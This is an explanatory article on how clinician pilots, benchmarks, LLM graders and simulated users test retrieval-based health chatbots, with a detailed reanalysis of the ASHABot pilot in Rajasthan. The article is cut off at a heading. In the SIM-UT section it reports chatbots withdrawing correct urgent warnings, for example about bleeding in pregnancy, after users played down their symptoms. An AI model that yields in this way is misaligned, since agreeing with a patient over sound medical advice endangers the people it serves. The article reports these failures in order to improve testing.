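# Testing a medical chatbot's knowledge base with clinicians before field release: methods and limits

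## What the chatbot consists of and what a clinician pilot examines

A retrieval-grounded health chatbot answers medical questions in ordinary language, often over a messaging service such as WhatsApp, using a fixed collection of documents. This collection, called its knowledge base, consists of treatment guidelines, training manuals, hospital leaflets and approved answers that the builders have chosen. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes the replies. Builders base the replies on documents because such a model can write fluent but false statements and may lack recent or local knowledge. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program first finds passages relevant to the question and the language model then writes an answer from them.

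Builders often run a clinician pilot before giving patients or health workers access to the chatbot. Test users (staff members or volunteers standing in for the intended users) ask the chatbot questions, and reviewers (clinicians or other domain experts) judge the answers. The builders then correct the system and repeat the process. Each cycle is called a pilot round. How much the reviewers can find depends on how the chatbot works inside, because several programs handle each question in turn and any of them can spoil the answer.

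### One spoken question, step by step

Suppose a woman in her eighth month of pregnancy sends a voice message in Hindi. She has had a severe headache and blurred sight since yesterday, and she asks whether she can take a painkiller. The chatbot should tell her to go to a hospital now. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a maternal-health chatbot in India, classes severe headache with visual changes in pregnancy as an immediate emergency.

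Her answer depends first on the builders' earlier work of collecting documents and cutting them into passages, short pieces that a program can find separately. A document may be wrong or outdated, or its advice may be right for another place but not for hers. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes an eye hospital in Bangalore whose doctors often prefer a cheaper manual operation to the cataract technique that prevails worldwide, so a good international leaflet could mislead their patients. It is also possible that no document covers the question. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), an early list of what goes wrong in such systems, begins with missing content.

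When the message arrives, speech recognition turns it into text, with accuracy that varies a great deal by language. *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026) presents 6,000 health dialogues with recorded user speech and material from the World Health Organization. The best recogniser in its tests got about 2% of words wrong in Spanish and 3% in English, but 23% in Arabic and 24% in Chinese. Hindi was not among the languages tested. If the recogniser misses the word for "blurred", the text describes an ordinary headache instead of an emergency, and the later steps may then answer the wrong question even if they work perfectly.

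Many systems next translate the text into English, which can introduce errors in names and local terms. In *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024), the program translated "ASHA", the title of India's community health workers, as "hope". Jha and colleagues avoid part of the problem by searching with the original wording and keeping the English version for components that need it.

The search usually combines two methods. One looks for passages that share words with the question. The other converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the passages closest to the question. For the woman with the headache, the likely fault is that the search returns advice on headaches and painkillers in pregnancy but misses the page on danger signs.

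Jha and colleagues tested their search on 100 artificial questions, each of which had on average 6.5 passages containing part of the answer. In the configuration they finally chose, the first five results included at least one of these passages for 74% of questions, but on average only 29% of all the relevant passages. The second figure could not have reached 100%, because five results cannot include 6.5 passages. Still, a chatbot can easily find something useful and miss the sentence that changes the advice. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts judged search results for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of medical exams. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. The system tested searched a broad medical collection, which is harder than searching a small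 curated one, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to a hospital's chatbot.

After the search, the system selects which passages the language model will see. Passing on more passages is not necessarily safer, because irrelevant ones interfere with the model's work. In *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice*, a small language model that filtered the search results picked exactly the right set 21% of the time from five candidates and 14% of the time from fifty. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in answer quality, which peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined, even as the right evidence became more likely to be among them.

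The language model then writes the answer. It may misread a passage, for instance by applying advice for the weeks after birth to a woman who is still pregnant. It may omit a warning that the passages contain. Or it may make an unsupported addition, a statement that appears in no passage and may or may not be true. Kim and colleagues could separate some of these faults because their experts had listed the essential facts for every question. When the search had found a fact but GPT-4o did not cite the passage, the answer included the fact 58.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% when the same model answered without documents. Adding the documents also lowered the share of answers free of factual errors from 68% to 62%. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the size of that drop is weak evidence about a chatbot built on a current one. But the finding is a reason not to assume that an answer is sounder because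 it comes with sources.

Most health chatbots also have a rule to answer "I don't know" when they find no adequate support in the knowledge base. The rule can fail by letting through questions the chatbot should decline or by blocking questions it should answer. GPT-4.1, the best filter in the tests of *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice*, recognised 43% of unanswerable questions in English, 14% in Chinese and in Spanish, and none in Arabic. These figures come from a tenth of the test set and are all multiples of one seventh, so they are probably based on very few questions and give only a rough idea of how weak the filter is. Three maternal-health experts checked 17 real questions to which the chatbot of Jha and colleagues had replied with a pre-written template. They found two wrong decisions, both refusals of questions it should have answered.

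Some builders add separate safety checks to this chain for emergencies. Jha and colleagues put one before the search, which compares the message with rules and a list of emergency symptoms and can immediately send a template written by experts. A second check comes after the answer. Together, the checks caught 239 of 270 test messages that called for same-day or emergency care and missed 31. They also raised 24 false alarms on 180 harmless messages.

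In the last step, the chatbot translates the English answer back into Hindi and, if the user wants, converts it to speech. A correct English answer can lose its meaning at this step, or not be translated at all. In the MATRI project, for example, the emergency templates existed at first only in English.

A reviewer who reads only the final text sees little of this. According to *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), missing a relevant passage can by itself lead the chatbot to give an incomplete answer, invent content or refuse needlessly. An incomplete answer can also result from information missing from the documents or from an omission by the model. To tell these causes apart, a reviewer has to look at the retrieved passages as well as the answer.

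### How a clinician pilot differs from other tests

Builders and researchers use "pilot", "evaluation" and "validation" loosely, and a chatbot described as tested may have gone through any of the following.

| Activity | Source of the questions | Judge | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician pilot | Test users, before release | Clinicians and other experts | Whether the answers are correct, complete and safe |
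| Automated benchmark | A fixed file of questions | A program or another language model | Match with stored answers or labels |
| Usability test | Intended users or volunteers | The same people | Ease of use, trust, willingness to use it |
| Clinical trial | Patients and staff in actual care | Assessors of health outcomes | Effect on health against a comparison group |
| Checking of live answers | Real users | Clinicians on duty | Whether each answer needs correction |

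A benchmark is easy to repeat, so it suits comparing many versions of a search program, but its labels may not be authoritative. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a pair of benchmarks for maternal, newborn, child and reproductive health, draws its medical questions from seven expert sources and distinguishes passages that answer a question from those merely on the topic. It still lists validation against midwives, rather than other models, as a next step. An LLM grader, a language model that scores the chatbot's answers, can also reward the wrong things. It took clinicians to notice that the first versions of the grader built by Jha and colleagues penalised "I don't know" answers, favoured fluent unsupported claims and marked India-specific guidance as incorrect.

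In usability tests, people report how the chatbot felt to use. Twenty-five volunteers tried the prototype in *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* and found it easy and generally useful, though they were less satisfied with it than with the World Health Organization's website. No healthcare professional had validated the dataset behind it. A chatbot that is pleasant to use could score well on such a test even if its dataset contained a wrong dose.

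A clinical trial measures what happens to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language-model assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The assistant advised clinicians rather than patients, but the trial is relevant to whether a chatbot's good answers lead to better health. Expert reviewers rated the assisted clinicians' notes and treatment plans higher, but treatment failure within 14 days was nearly the same, at 2.2% with the assistant and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the estimate favoured the assistant, but chance could not be ruled out. The trial was also too small to show whether the assistant affected rare severe harms. Simulations run afterwards suggested that detecting modest differences in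 these would take more than 100,000 patients.

Checking live answers most closely resembles a clinician pilot, since clinicians read individual replies in both. In a pilot, however, they read the replies before anyone has acted on them. CataractBot sends its answer to the patient at once with the label "unverified", and a doctor confirms or corrects it later. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (2024), a study of CataractBot in use, reports that if the operating doctor has not done so within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor. Three hours hardly matters for a question about when to wash one's hair after surgery, but the woman with the headache may already have taken her painkiller and gone to bed.

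These activities complement each other, and a serious project uses several. Jha and colleagues ran benchmarks for search and for emergencies, used an LLM to grade answers to 781 real questions, and asked three experts to rate 59 answers. They then released the chatbot to a random half of about 30,000 WhatsApp users. They call this last stage a pilot, although it was field use. People with the new chatbot sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages as people with the older system, but the researchers point out that this does not establish better knowledge or better health.

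The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) divides evaluation into four levels: whether the system performs as intended, whether people use it, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether it improves outcomes such as health. A clinician pilot belongs to the first level. The playbook's minimum for this level is 30 to 50 test items, expert review of the answers, at least one safety measure, and a pass mark that the system must reach before deployment.

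### Three questions for a pilot

Builders can use a pilot to ask whether the content of the knowledge base is correct, whether the system uses that content correctly, and whether the system as a whole is safe enough to release.

A single rating of the final answer does not show whether the knowledge base is correct, whether the search found the right content, or whether the chatbot used it properly. A chatbot can faithfully repeat an outdated dose from its knowledge base. It can also give correct advice when its search finds nothing, because the language model draws on its training, which the builders meant to prevent. The reviewer will mark that answer correct, but the chatbot may answer the next question of the same kind wrongly. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, similarly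 distinguish factuality, which is correctness against an outside standard, from grounding, which is support from the retrieved passages. They add that an answer can have both and still be unsafe, for example because it leaves out a warning.

Deciding whether to release the chatbot also requires a different kind of judgement. Severe errors matter most here. These are wrong or missing statements that could cause serious harm if a user acted on them, and an average score can hide one among ninety-nine good replies about diet. Someone has to decide, preferably before seeing the results, how many severe errors are tolerable and how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid them. Abrol, Chia and colleagues note in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so a correct answer in one test is evidence, but no guarantee,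 that the model will answer correctly again.

### How common expert review is

The best count of current practice comes from a scoping review that Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026. A scoping review maps what researchers have done without pooling their results. This one covers 157 studies of RAG systems in health care published between January 2024 and May 2026.

Of these studies, 140 (89.2%) tested their systems only offline, outside any clinical workflow or real deployment. People judged the output in 94 studies (59.9%), but only 26 of those 94 (27.7%) reported how closely the raters agreed. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the chatbots or from the raters. Retrieval was the defining feature of every system in the review, but only 47 studies (29.9%) evaluated it separately. Forty-five (28.7%) formally evaluated safety.

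The 89.2% is less worrying than it looks, because clinician pilots take place before release and with test users, so most would fall into the offline group. The figure for human evaluation probably overstates how common clinician pilots are, because it includes any human raters and any design, even a single round of scoring with no correction afterwards. The review also counts only what researchers reported, which may be less than what they did, and it omits chatbots whose builders published nothing.

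For the three questions above, the figures on retrieval and safety are more troubling. About 70% of the studies did not separately report whether the search found the right material, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer in them came from the search or from the writing. The category "formal safety evaluation" is also broad. In 22 of the 45 studies that had one, it consisted mainly of a safety, harm or risk score within a larger rating form.

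## One pilot from start to finish: ASHABot in Rajasthan

The builders of ASHABot published counts for most steps of their testing in 2024, so readers can follow the pilot from the first collected questions to the decision to release.

The chatbot serves India's ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), volunteers who visit pregnant women, check on newborns and give advice on vaccination and contraception. According to Ramjee and colleagues, India has nearly a million ASHAs, who each get three to four weeks of initial training and cover about 1,000 people. An ASHA usually takes her questions to her supervisor, an auxiliary nurse-midwife (ANM) who has 18 months of training and typically meets her once a week. Khushi Baby, a non-profit organisation in Rajasthan, and Microsoft Research built the chatbot so that ASHAs could also ask questions on WhatsApp, in Hindi, by text or voice.

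ASHABot uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write its answers. Its knowledge base contains around 40 documents from the Indian government, UNICEF and other health bodies, according to Microsoft Research's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*. If the chatbot finds no answer, it replies that it does not know and forwards the question to several ANMs. Once at least three have sent relevant replies, the system combines these into one answer, following the majority where they conflict.

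The team adapted the software from CataractBot, the eye-hospital chatbot, where a doctor checks every answer. The ANMs were too busy for that, so ASHABot sends them only the questions it cannot answer. A wrong answer that sounds confident therefore reaches the ASHA before any expert has seen it, and she may repeat it to a mother the same morning. Staff monitored the conversations during field use, but they could only catch a mistake after the chatbot had sent it. Testing before release therefore had to catch more of the errors than it did at the hospital.

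ASHABot dates from 2024 and used GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI retired two of GPT-4's successors, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Newer models probably handle Hindi better, so ASHABot's error rates are a poor guide to chatbots built today. Its problems with documents remain more relevant, because a better model still can't retrieve a dose that no document contains and still has to handle disagreements between official documents.

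### Filling gaps in the knowledge base

The first knowledge base was the government's seven-part training module for ASHAs. Khushi Baby then collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask and put them to the chatbot. It could not answer 76 of them (39%), mainly because the module did not cover the topic. The team added documents on the missing topics and went through the process twice.

This kind of round takes little effort because anyone can see when a chatbot has declined to answer, and each refusal is evidence of a topic that may need to be added. The result would also have been hard to guess from reading the module, since one would expect the official course for ASHAs to cover most of their common questions.

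Builders learn little from counting refusals about the answers the chatbot does give. Ramjee and colleagues do not report checking the other 121 answers at this stage. They also do not report how many of the 76 questions the chatbot could answer after the additions. Adding documents on a topic makes it more likely that two of them will conflict. Such conflicts came up in the next round, though it is unclear whether the added documents were involved.

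### Field workers judge 374 answers

From March to May 2024, the team tested the whole system with users from Khushi Baby and the research group, 19 acting as ASHAs and 10 as ANMs. Khushi Baby's field workers asked 374 questions and marked each answer for accuracy and completeness.

| Verdict | Answers | Share of all 374 | Share of the 299 actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 273 | 73.0% | 91.3% |
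| Accurate but incomplete | 17 | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Inaccurate | 9 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| "I don't know" | 75 | 20.1% | – |

One could report from these counts that the chatbot succeeded 73% of the time, that 91% of its answers were accurate and complete, or that 97% were accurate. An ASHA who needs help would care most about the first figure. Someone worried about harm would look at the nine inaccurate and 17 incomplete answers.

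The reviewers in this round were field workers, not doctors. They are Khushi Baby's direct contacts with ASHAs and ANMs, so they know how an ASHA phrases a question and which Hindi words she would find odd. They are less likely to notice that a newborn's dose is too high or that an answer about bleeding leaves out a danger sign. The nine inaccuracies are those that experienced people without a medical degree could recognise, so the true number may be higher.

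Ramjee and colleagues trace three of the nine to discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent dosages. They give no cause for the other six. In those three cases, the builders had sensibly used official sources, and the chatbot may have repeated them accurately. The team added doctor-verified answers to the knowledge base and instructed the chatbot to prioritize recent updates.

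That repair fails if an ASHA words her question so that the search returns only the old document, because the model then doesn't receive the new answer. Removing or correcting the faulty passage would be safer, but a small team may not feel entitled to alter a text that the government has approved.

### Repairing translation, speech and style

Translation and transcription errors, such as rendering "ASHA" as "hope", caused most of the 75 "I don't know" answers, but not most of the 76 refusals in the first round. These errors became easier to see once the largest gaps in the documents had been filled.

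To deal with mistranslation, the team tried three ways of giving the question to GPT-4. The original Hindi produced 32 "I don't know" answers, the English translation 35, and the two together 32. The team chose to supply both, although the counts were close and Hindi alone did as well as the combination. A reasonable argument for sending both is that the model can compare the versions when one makes no sense. In later field use, it correctly interpreted a question about a baby's "slow mother-in-law" (*saas*) as one about slow breathing (*saans*).

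Ramjee and colleagues also do not specify which questions they used in the experiment, so it is unclear how many of the 75 failures the change repaired. They do not report whether the answers that replaced refusals were correct, and replacing an "I don't know" with a wrong answer would have made the chatbot worse.

Speech recognition made mistakes with names, often transcribing "Antara", the Indian name of an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna". The team wrote a dictionary to correct such errors, with four pairs of words at first. A dictionary can correct only errors that someone has already noticed. Conference slides by Ramjee and colleagues show "Antara" also transcribed as "Antarctica", which an entry for "Anna" would not correct.

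For voice messages that it answered with "I don't know", the chatbot began showing the ASHA its transcript of her question so that she could see what had gone wrong and ask again. This is a sensible fix for refusals, but the transcript accompanies only the "I don't know" message. If the system mistranscribes a question and gives a fluent answer from a passage on the wrong subject, the ASHA would have to notice from the answer itself that it belongs to another question.

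Test users also found the chatbot's Hindi "too pure", meaning too formal. The team had been translating answers into Hindi with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and now tried GPT-4 instead. Khushi Baby rated how hard 26 answers were to understand in both versions, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Azure's translations averaged 1.92 (standard deviation 1.29) and GPT-4's averaged 1.58 (standard deviation 0.90), and the team switched to GPT-4. With only 26 answers and such varied ratings, the difference could be due to chance. More seriously, the team reports no separate check that the new translations kept the medical meaning, and a translation that drops a "not" can still be easy to understand.

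### The doctors' review and the comparison with experts

Two doctors on the research team then used their own medical knowledge to rate answers. Doctor 1 reviewed 63 and Doctor 2 reviewed 100. They scored accuracy, completeness and a measure called "subset", which is high when an answer contains nothing beyond what it should. The average accuracy score was 93.65% from Doctor 1 and 85.00% from Doctor 2. Ramjee and colleagues do not report whether the two doctors reviewed any of the same answers, so the difference may come from how the doctors scored or from which answers each reviewed.

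In a separate evaluation, the team drew 50 of the test users' questions at random. Doctors, ANMs and community health officers (nurses with a bachelor's degree who supervise ANMs) answered them independently. An LLM grader then compared the chatbot's answers with these reference answers.

| Reference answers from | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 87.88% | 67.33% |
| Community health officers | 93.65% | 63.27% |
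| ANMs | 96.08% | 59.86% |

The chatbot's accuracy was highest when measured against the ANMs, who have the least training of the three groups, and lowest when measured against the doctors. Agreement with an ANM is weaker evidence than agreement with a doctor, because the chatbot and the ANM can share a misconception.

The two doctors who read the chatbot's answers scored them 89% and 95% for completeness, but the chatbot got only 67% when the grader compared its answers with ones doctors had written. Part of the gap comes from the grader's strictness, because it withheld the top mark if the chatbot left out anything in the reference answer, important or not. The gap also fits a familiar difficulty in reviewing. Without a reference answer written beforehand, a reader of a fluent answer has to think of what is missing.

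The evidence that the grader is reliable is limited. The first author rated randomly chosen answers by hand, compared her ratings with the grader's, and adjusted its instructions. Microsoft Research describes her background as human-centred design, so this check relied on a designer's judgment rather than a clinician's.

Ramjee and colleagues write that accuracy of 85% or higher "in all cases" gave them the confidence to deploy. The lowest of the five accuracy figures, two from the doctors and three from the comparison, is exactly 85.00%. The team seems to have settled on this description after seeing the results, since the paper mentions no pass mark chosen in advance. Khushi Baby and local government officials also approved the release. In May 2024 the chatbot went first to only 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs, and a field worker trained them and stayed in touch. The training for ASHAs included a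 warning that the chatbot could be wrong.

### What "85%" means

The published figures do not fit the way most readers would interpret 85% accuracy, which is that 85 of 100 answers were correct. If Doctor 2 had marked 85 answers right and 15 wrong, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around their average, would be about 36 percentage points, but the published value is 19.75.

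A better explanation comes from the LLM grader's instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 3. Dividing each rating by three gives scores of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Ramjee and colleagues do not publish the doctors' individual ratings or explain how they converted them to percentages, so what follows is an inference that readers can check.

Let *t*, *m* and *l* be the numbers of top, middle and lowest ratings from Doctor 2. There were 100 answers and the average was 85%, so

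*t* + *m* + *l* = 100 and *t* + (2/3)*m* + (1/3)*l* = 85.

It follows that *m* = 155 − 2*t* and *l* = *t* − 55. The average alone therefore allows anything from no lowest ratings (55 top and 45 middle) to 22 of them (77 top and 1 middle). The standard deviation settles the matter. With 60 top, 35 middle and 5 lowest ratings, the squared distances from the average add up to

60 × 0.15² + 35 × 0.1833² + 5 × 0.5167² = 3.861.

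Dividing by 99, as is usual for a sample of 100, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 19.75%. With one fewer top rating it would be 19.17%, and with one more it would be 20.31%.

For Doctor 1, 57 top ratings and 6 lowest ratings give an average of (57 + 6 × 1/3) / 63 = 93.65%. The standard deviation is the square root of (57 × 0.0635² + 6 × 0.6032²) / 62, or 19.73%. Both match the published values, and no other combination on this scale does. The more obvious scoring of 0, 1/2 and 1 cannot reproduce the published figures for either doctor. For Doctor 2, it could not produce a standard deviation below 23%.

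The scale also reproduces the doctors' other four results to the second decimal, which makes coincidence unlikely.

| Doctor and measure | Published average ± standard deviation | Top | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1, accuracy | 93.65 ± 19.73 | 57 | 0 | 6 |
| Doctor 1, subset | 96.30 ± 10.56 | 56 | 7 | 0 |
| Doctor 1, completeness | 89.42 ± 15.64 | 43 | 20 | 0 |
| Doctor 2, accuracy | 85.00 ± 19.75 | 60 | 35 | 5 |
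| Doctor 2, subset | 82.00 ± 17.36 | 47 | 52 | 1 |
| Doctor 2, completeness | 94.67 ± 12.28 | 84 | 16 | 0 |

If the reconstruction is right, a chatbot whose every answer got the lowest rating would still score 33%, so an accuracy of 85% is a good deal less impressive than it sounds.

The averages are also a misleading way to compare the two doctors. Doctor 2's average is almost nine points lower, yet Doctor 2 gave the lowest rating to 5% of answers, compared with 9.5% for Doctor 1. Doctor 2's average is lower because Doctor 2 gave 35 middle ratings, while Doctor 1 gave none. Perhaps Doctor 1 treated accuracy as a yes-or-no question.

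The paper does not explain what Doctor 2 meant by a middle rating for accuracy. It may have meant "partly wrong", in which case 40 of 100 answers had some fault in accuracy. Or it may have meant that the answer included information the doctor would not have given and could not confirm. The grader's instructions call for "NA" instead of a middle accuracy rating in that case, and Doctor 2's many middle ratings for "subset" also suggest this second meaning. The same judgements would have given Doctor 2 a figure of 95% if the team had left the 35 answers with middle ratings out of the average, and 60% if it had counted only top ratings.

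The grader's comparison seems to leave such answers out. On the same scale, its accuracy figures of 88%, 94% and 96% fit only 22 scorable answers for the doctors' references, 21 for the health officers' and 17 for the ANMs', of which 4, 2 and 1 got the lowest rating. More than half of the 50 answers would then have no accuracy score, apparently because they contained something that the reference did not. These counts are less certain than those for the doctors' ratings, because some of the grader's other figures fit the scale only approximately. If the counts are right, the comparison skipped many of the answers that could contain an unsupported addition, and each accuracy figure rests on about twenty answers.

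The doctors' 11 lowest ratings matter most for the decision to release. Ramjee and colleagues do not describe these answers or report whether they corrected the faults behind them. Their later slides, under the heading of deployment safeguards, summarize the evaluation only as accuracies of 88%, 96% and 90%. Even the individual ratings might not show whether the 11 answers included a dangerous dose, because the scale does not measure severity. For example, the grader's instructions give the lowest accuracy rating, a 1, to two sample answers about cataract surgery. One gives a wrong telephone number for appointments, and the other recommends a light meal before surgery under general anaesthesia, when the patient's stomach should be empty.

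## Choosing the test questions

Reviewers can find a fault only if one of the test questions triggers it. ASHABot's 197 collected questions mainly exposed missing documents, and the 374 that field workers asked later revealed translation errors. If nobody in a pilot mentions blurred vision in late pregnancy, the ratings will be the same whether or not the chatbot recognises that emergency. Builders can get questions from several sources, but each leaves something out.

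### Questions from the intended users

The George Institute for Global Health, a research organisation, and the University of Oxford developed SMARThealth GPT, a chatbot for ASHAs who already used a pregnancy-care app in the Indian states of Haryana and Telangana. According to The George Institute's *Building AI Solutions Based on Essential Needs, Not Just Hype (Part 2)*, the team decided to ask the ASHAs for questions, although it was tempted to let ChatGPT generate them from the guidelines.

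The team wrote 120 questions by that account, or 130 according to The George Institute's *AI for Community Health Workers in India*, on topics from earlier focus groups. Groups of four ASHAs sorted the questions into three piles: often asked, sometimes asked and never asked. The ASHAs also contributed questions they found hard to answer, and the team ended up with nearly 200 questions from the two states.

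The test questions helped decide what belonged in the knowledge base. Al Ghadban, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming Healthcare Education*, describe how clinicians collected 37 Indian pregnancy guidelines and chose a smaller set for ASHAs. The team tested the chatbot on 130 questions using the smaller set. When it gave no answer, they tried the question again with the full collection to see which document was missing. The clinicians then either added that document or deliberately left the question unanswered. This approach is better than trying to eliminate every refusal, because some questions are beyond what an ASHA should handle.

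In a first clinical check, 14 clinicians rated answers to 180 questions developed with ASHAs. For 141 questions, everyone who rated the answer found it at least partly accurate and free of bias. For only 49 questions, everyone who rated the answer found it complete enough.

Sorting cards shows what ASHAs hear often, but it is a poor way to find dangerous gaps. An ASHA who doesn't know that blurred sight is a warning sign has no reason to ask about it, so she may put that card in the "never asked" pile. The researchers had also chosen the wording of the cards. When they asked ASHAs to type questions into the prototype, the first looked puzzled, and the second explained that she and her colleagues never typed on their phones but used dictation and voice messages. The team added voice input. A pilot with typed questions would have missed every speech-recognition error.

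Researchers can also clean up real questions too much. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 7,143 spoken questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. The workers first spent a day learning to include the patient's details, the background and their own assessment. Nurses then rejected 1,534 recordings, more than a fifth, because they were inaudible, ignored the format or lacked information that a clinician would need. The remaining questions suited the study, which compared the medical advice of language models with that of local clinicians. The rejected ones may be more useful for a chatbot pilot, since health workers in a hurry will send messages like these.

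### Questions from clinicians, documents and earlier services

Clinicians know which rare problems are dangerous, so they are the best source of deliberately hard cases. Jha and colleagues' partners wrote 150 patient profiles, of which 45 were immediate emergencies and 45 needed same-day care. In tests in three languages, the chatbot escalated 97% of the immediate emergencies but only 80% of the same-day cases. The team could not have seen this difference in its 781 logged questions, because the chatbot identified only four emergencies among them.

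Clinicians' questions are limited as tests because they tend to contain everything a clinician would want to know. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this matters. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in the UK acted them out, most of them with help from one of three language models. When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When participants described the same scenarios in their own words, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message left out information the model needed. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but builders can't check whether their chatbot does this if every test question is complete.

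A language model can also generate hundreds of questions from the guidelines at little cost. Since the builders know which passage each question came from, they can check whether the search finds that passage. But questions written from the documents cannot reveal what the documents leave out. Jha and colleagues, for example, restricted their 100 generated questions to ones that their documents could answer.

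Generated questions also differ from real ones in length and in the range of pages they cover. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports that generated questions covered the whole document collection, while real questions were short and repeatedly concerned the same few pages. A chatbot can therefore score well on generated questions and still fail on the pages people need most. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that real search queries were shorter, though in a set of only 82. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found generated questions fairly reliable for tuning the search, but they often produced a different ranking of language models than human-written questions did. Generated questions are thus useful for choosing between two search programs but much less useful for deciding whether to release a chatbot.

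Logs of an earlier service contain users' real spelling, mixtures of languages and vagueness, but they also reflect what that service could do. The 781 questions of Jha and colleagues came from a WhatsApp service with scripted messages, which stored the questions that its script could not answer. Questions that the script handled well are therefore missing, and users may have stopped asking about topics on which the service never helped them. The count of four emergencies is a minimum, because it includes only those that the chatbot's safety checks recognised.

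### Simulated users and the SIM-UT study

Most of these sources supply single questions, but some faults appear only when the user replies. Builders can look for these faults by having a language model play the user over several turns. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) did this with three health chatbots on WhatsApp.

| Country | Purpose of the chatbot | Scenarios per round | Rounds |
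|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Advice on children's ear and hearing problems | 19, rising to 37 | 3 |
| Kenya | Diabetes and lifestyle coaching for women | 15, rising to 55 | 4 |
| India | Deciding who can safely join a breathing-rehabilitation programme | 43 | 2 |

Each simulated user had a persona (the person's lasting traits) and a scenario (the reason for writing that day). One Kenyan persona can afford only maize and wheat flour, mixes Swahili with English, and loses patience when the chatbot recommends brown rice. In one South African scenario, a child with an ear infection develops a fever and a stiff neck. The researchers used five personas in South Africa and ten in Kenya. Local experts compared the simulated messages with real ones until they judged the simulated messages realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the users in conversations of up to ten exchanges and graded the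 conversations. Each chatbot ran in two versions, one on a general model (ChatGPT or Claude) and one on MedGemma, an openly available medical model.

The chatbots' most important fault was withdrawing correct warnings when users played down their symptoms. When a woman 18 weeks pregnant reported bleeding, the chatbot rightly treated it as urgent. She then suggested that it was only from sex and had already stopped, and the chatbot agreed that this was usually not a problem. At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept its warning in only two of the nine scenarios in which the user played down her symptoms. After the team changed the instructions and the software around the model, both versions kept it in all nine. The South African chatbot improved less. In a case of suspected meningitis, it refused seven times to agree that the child could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more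 urgent than a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

A pilot with single questions would have recorded a correct answer in each of these cases, because the first reply was right. It would also have missed a fault in the Kenyan software that sent users back to the main menu after referring them to a clinician. After being sent back, one simulated user wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, and neither the chatbot nor a human received her message.

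Scores from successive rounds are harder to interpret when the questions change. In South Africa, the share of conversations that passed on communication quality rose from 42% to 97% for the ChatGPT version, while clinical safety began near the maximum and dipped slightly. Mittal and colleagues attribute the dip to harder scenarios added during testing. A chatbot's score can fall even though the chatbot has improved, or rise even though it has got worse. It would be better to compare rounds on a fixed core of questions and report results on new questions separately.

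In Kenya, the test itself was also faulty. During the first three rounds, all the simulated users wrote from one WhatsApp contact, and the chatbot kept the earlier conversations in memory. The team noticed only after the third round, when the chatbot addressed a farmer as the new mother from the previous scenario. The leftover memory may have made some earlier answers wrong and provided hints that made others right. The ChatGPT version's score for staying within its task rose from 40% to 95% over the four rounds, but the team fixed the test before the last round, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to corrections to the chatbot. Builders can avoid this problem by starting every test question in a fresh session and checking that the chatbot has kept no information about the previous user.

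In India, physiotherapists labelled all 43 scenarios beforehand, and the team used the same scenarios in both rounds. Accuracy rose from 86% to 92%, and the number of people wrongly admitted to the programme fell from four to none. This is good evidence that the team fixed the faults it had seen. To learn whether the fixes also work for other patients, a team needs scenarios that it didn't use while making them.

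Results from simulated users can differ from results with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on online-shopping tasks. The simulated users were more polite and asked more questions. On tasks where the shopping assistant always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded with 60% of simulated users, it succeeded with only 39% of the participants. Using a different model to play the user changed the overall success rate by up to nine percentage points. Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with simulated patients, and the results correlated only weakly with those from real people.

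Mittal and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling their simulated users to push back, and they still recommend monitoring after release. The dangerous replies they found are real faults, even though the users were simulated. Simulated conversations can't establish how often such replies would occur in use.

### Building a coverage table

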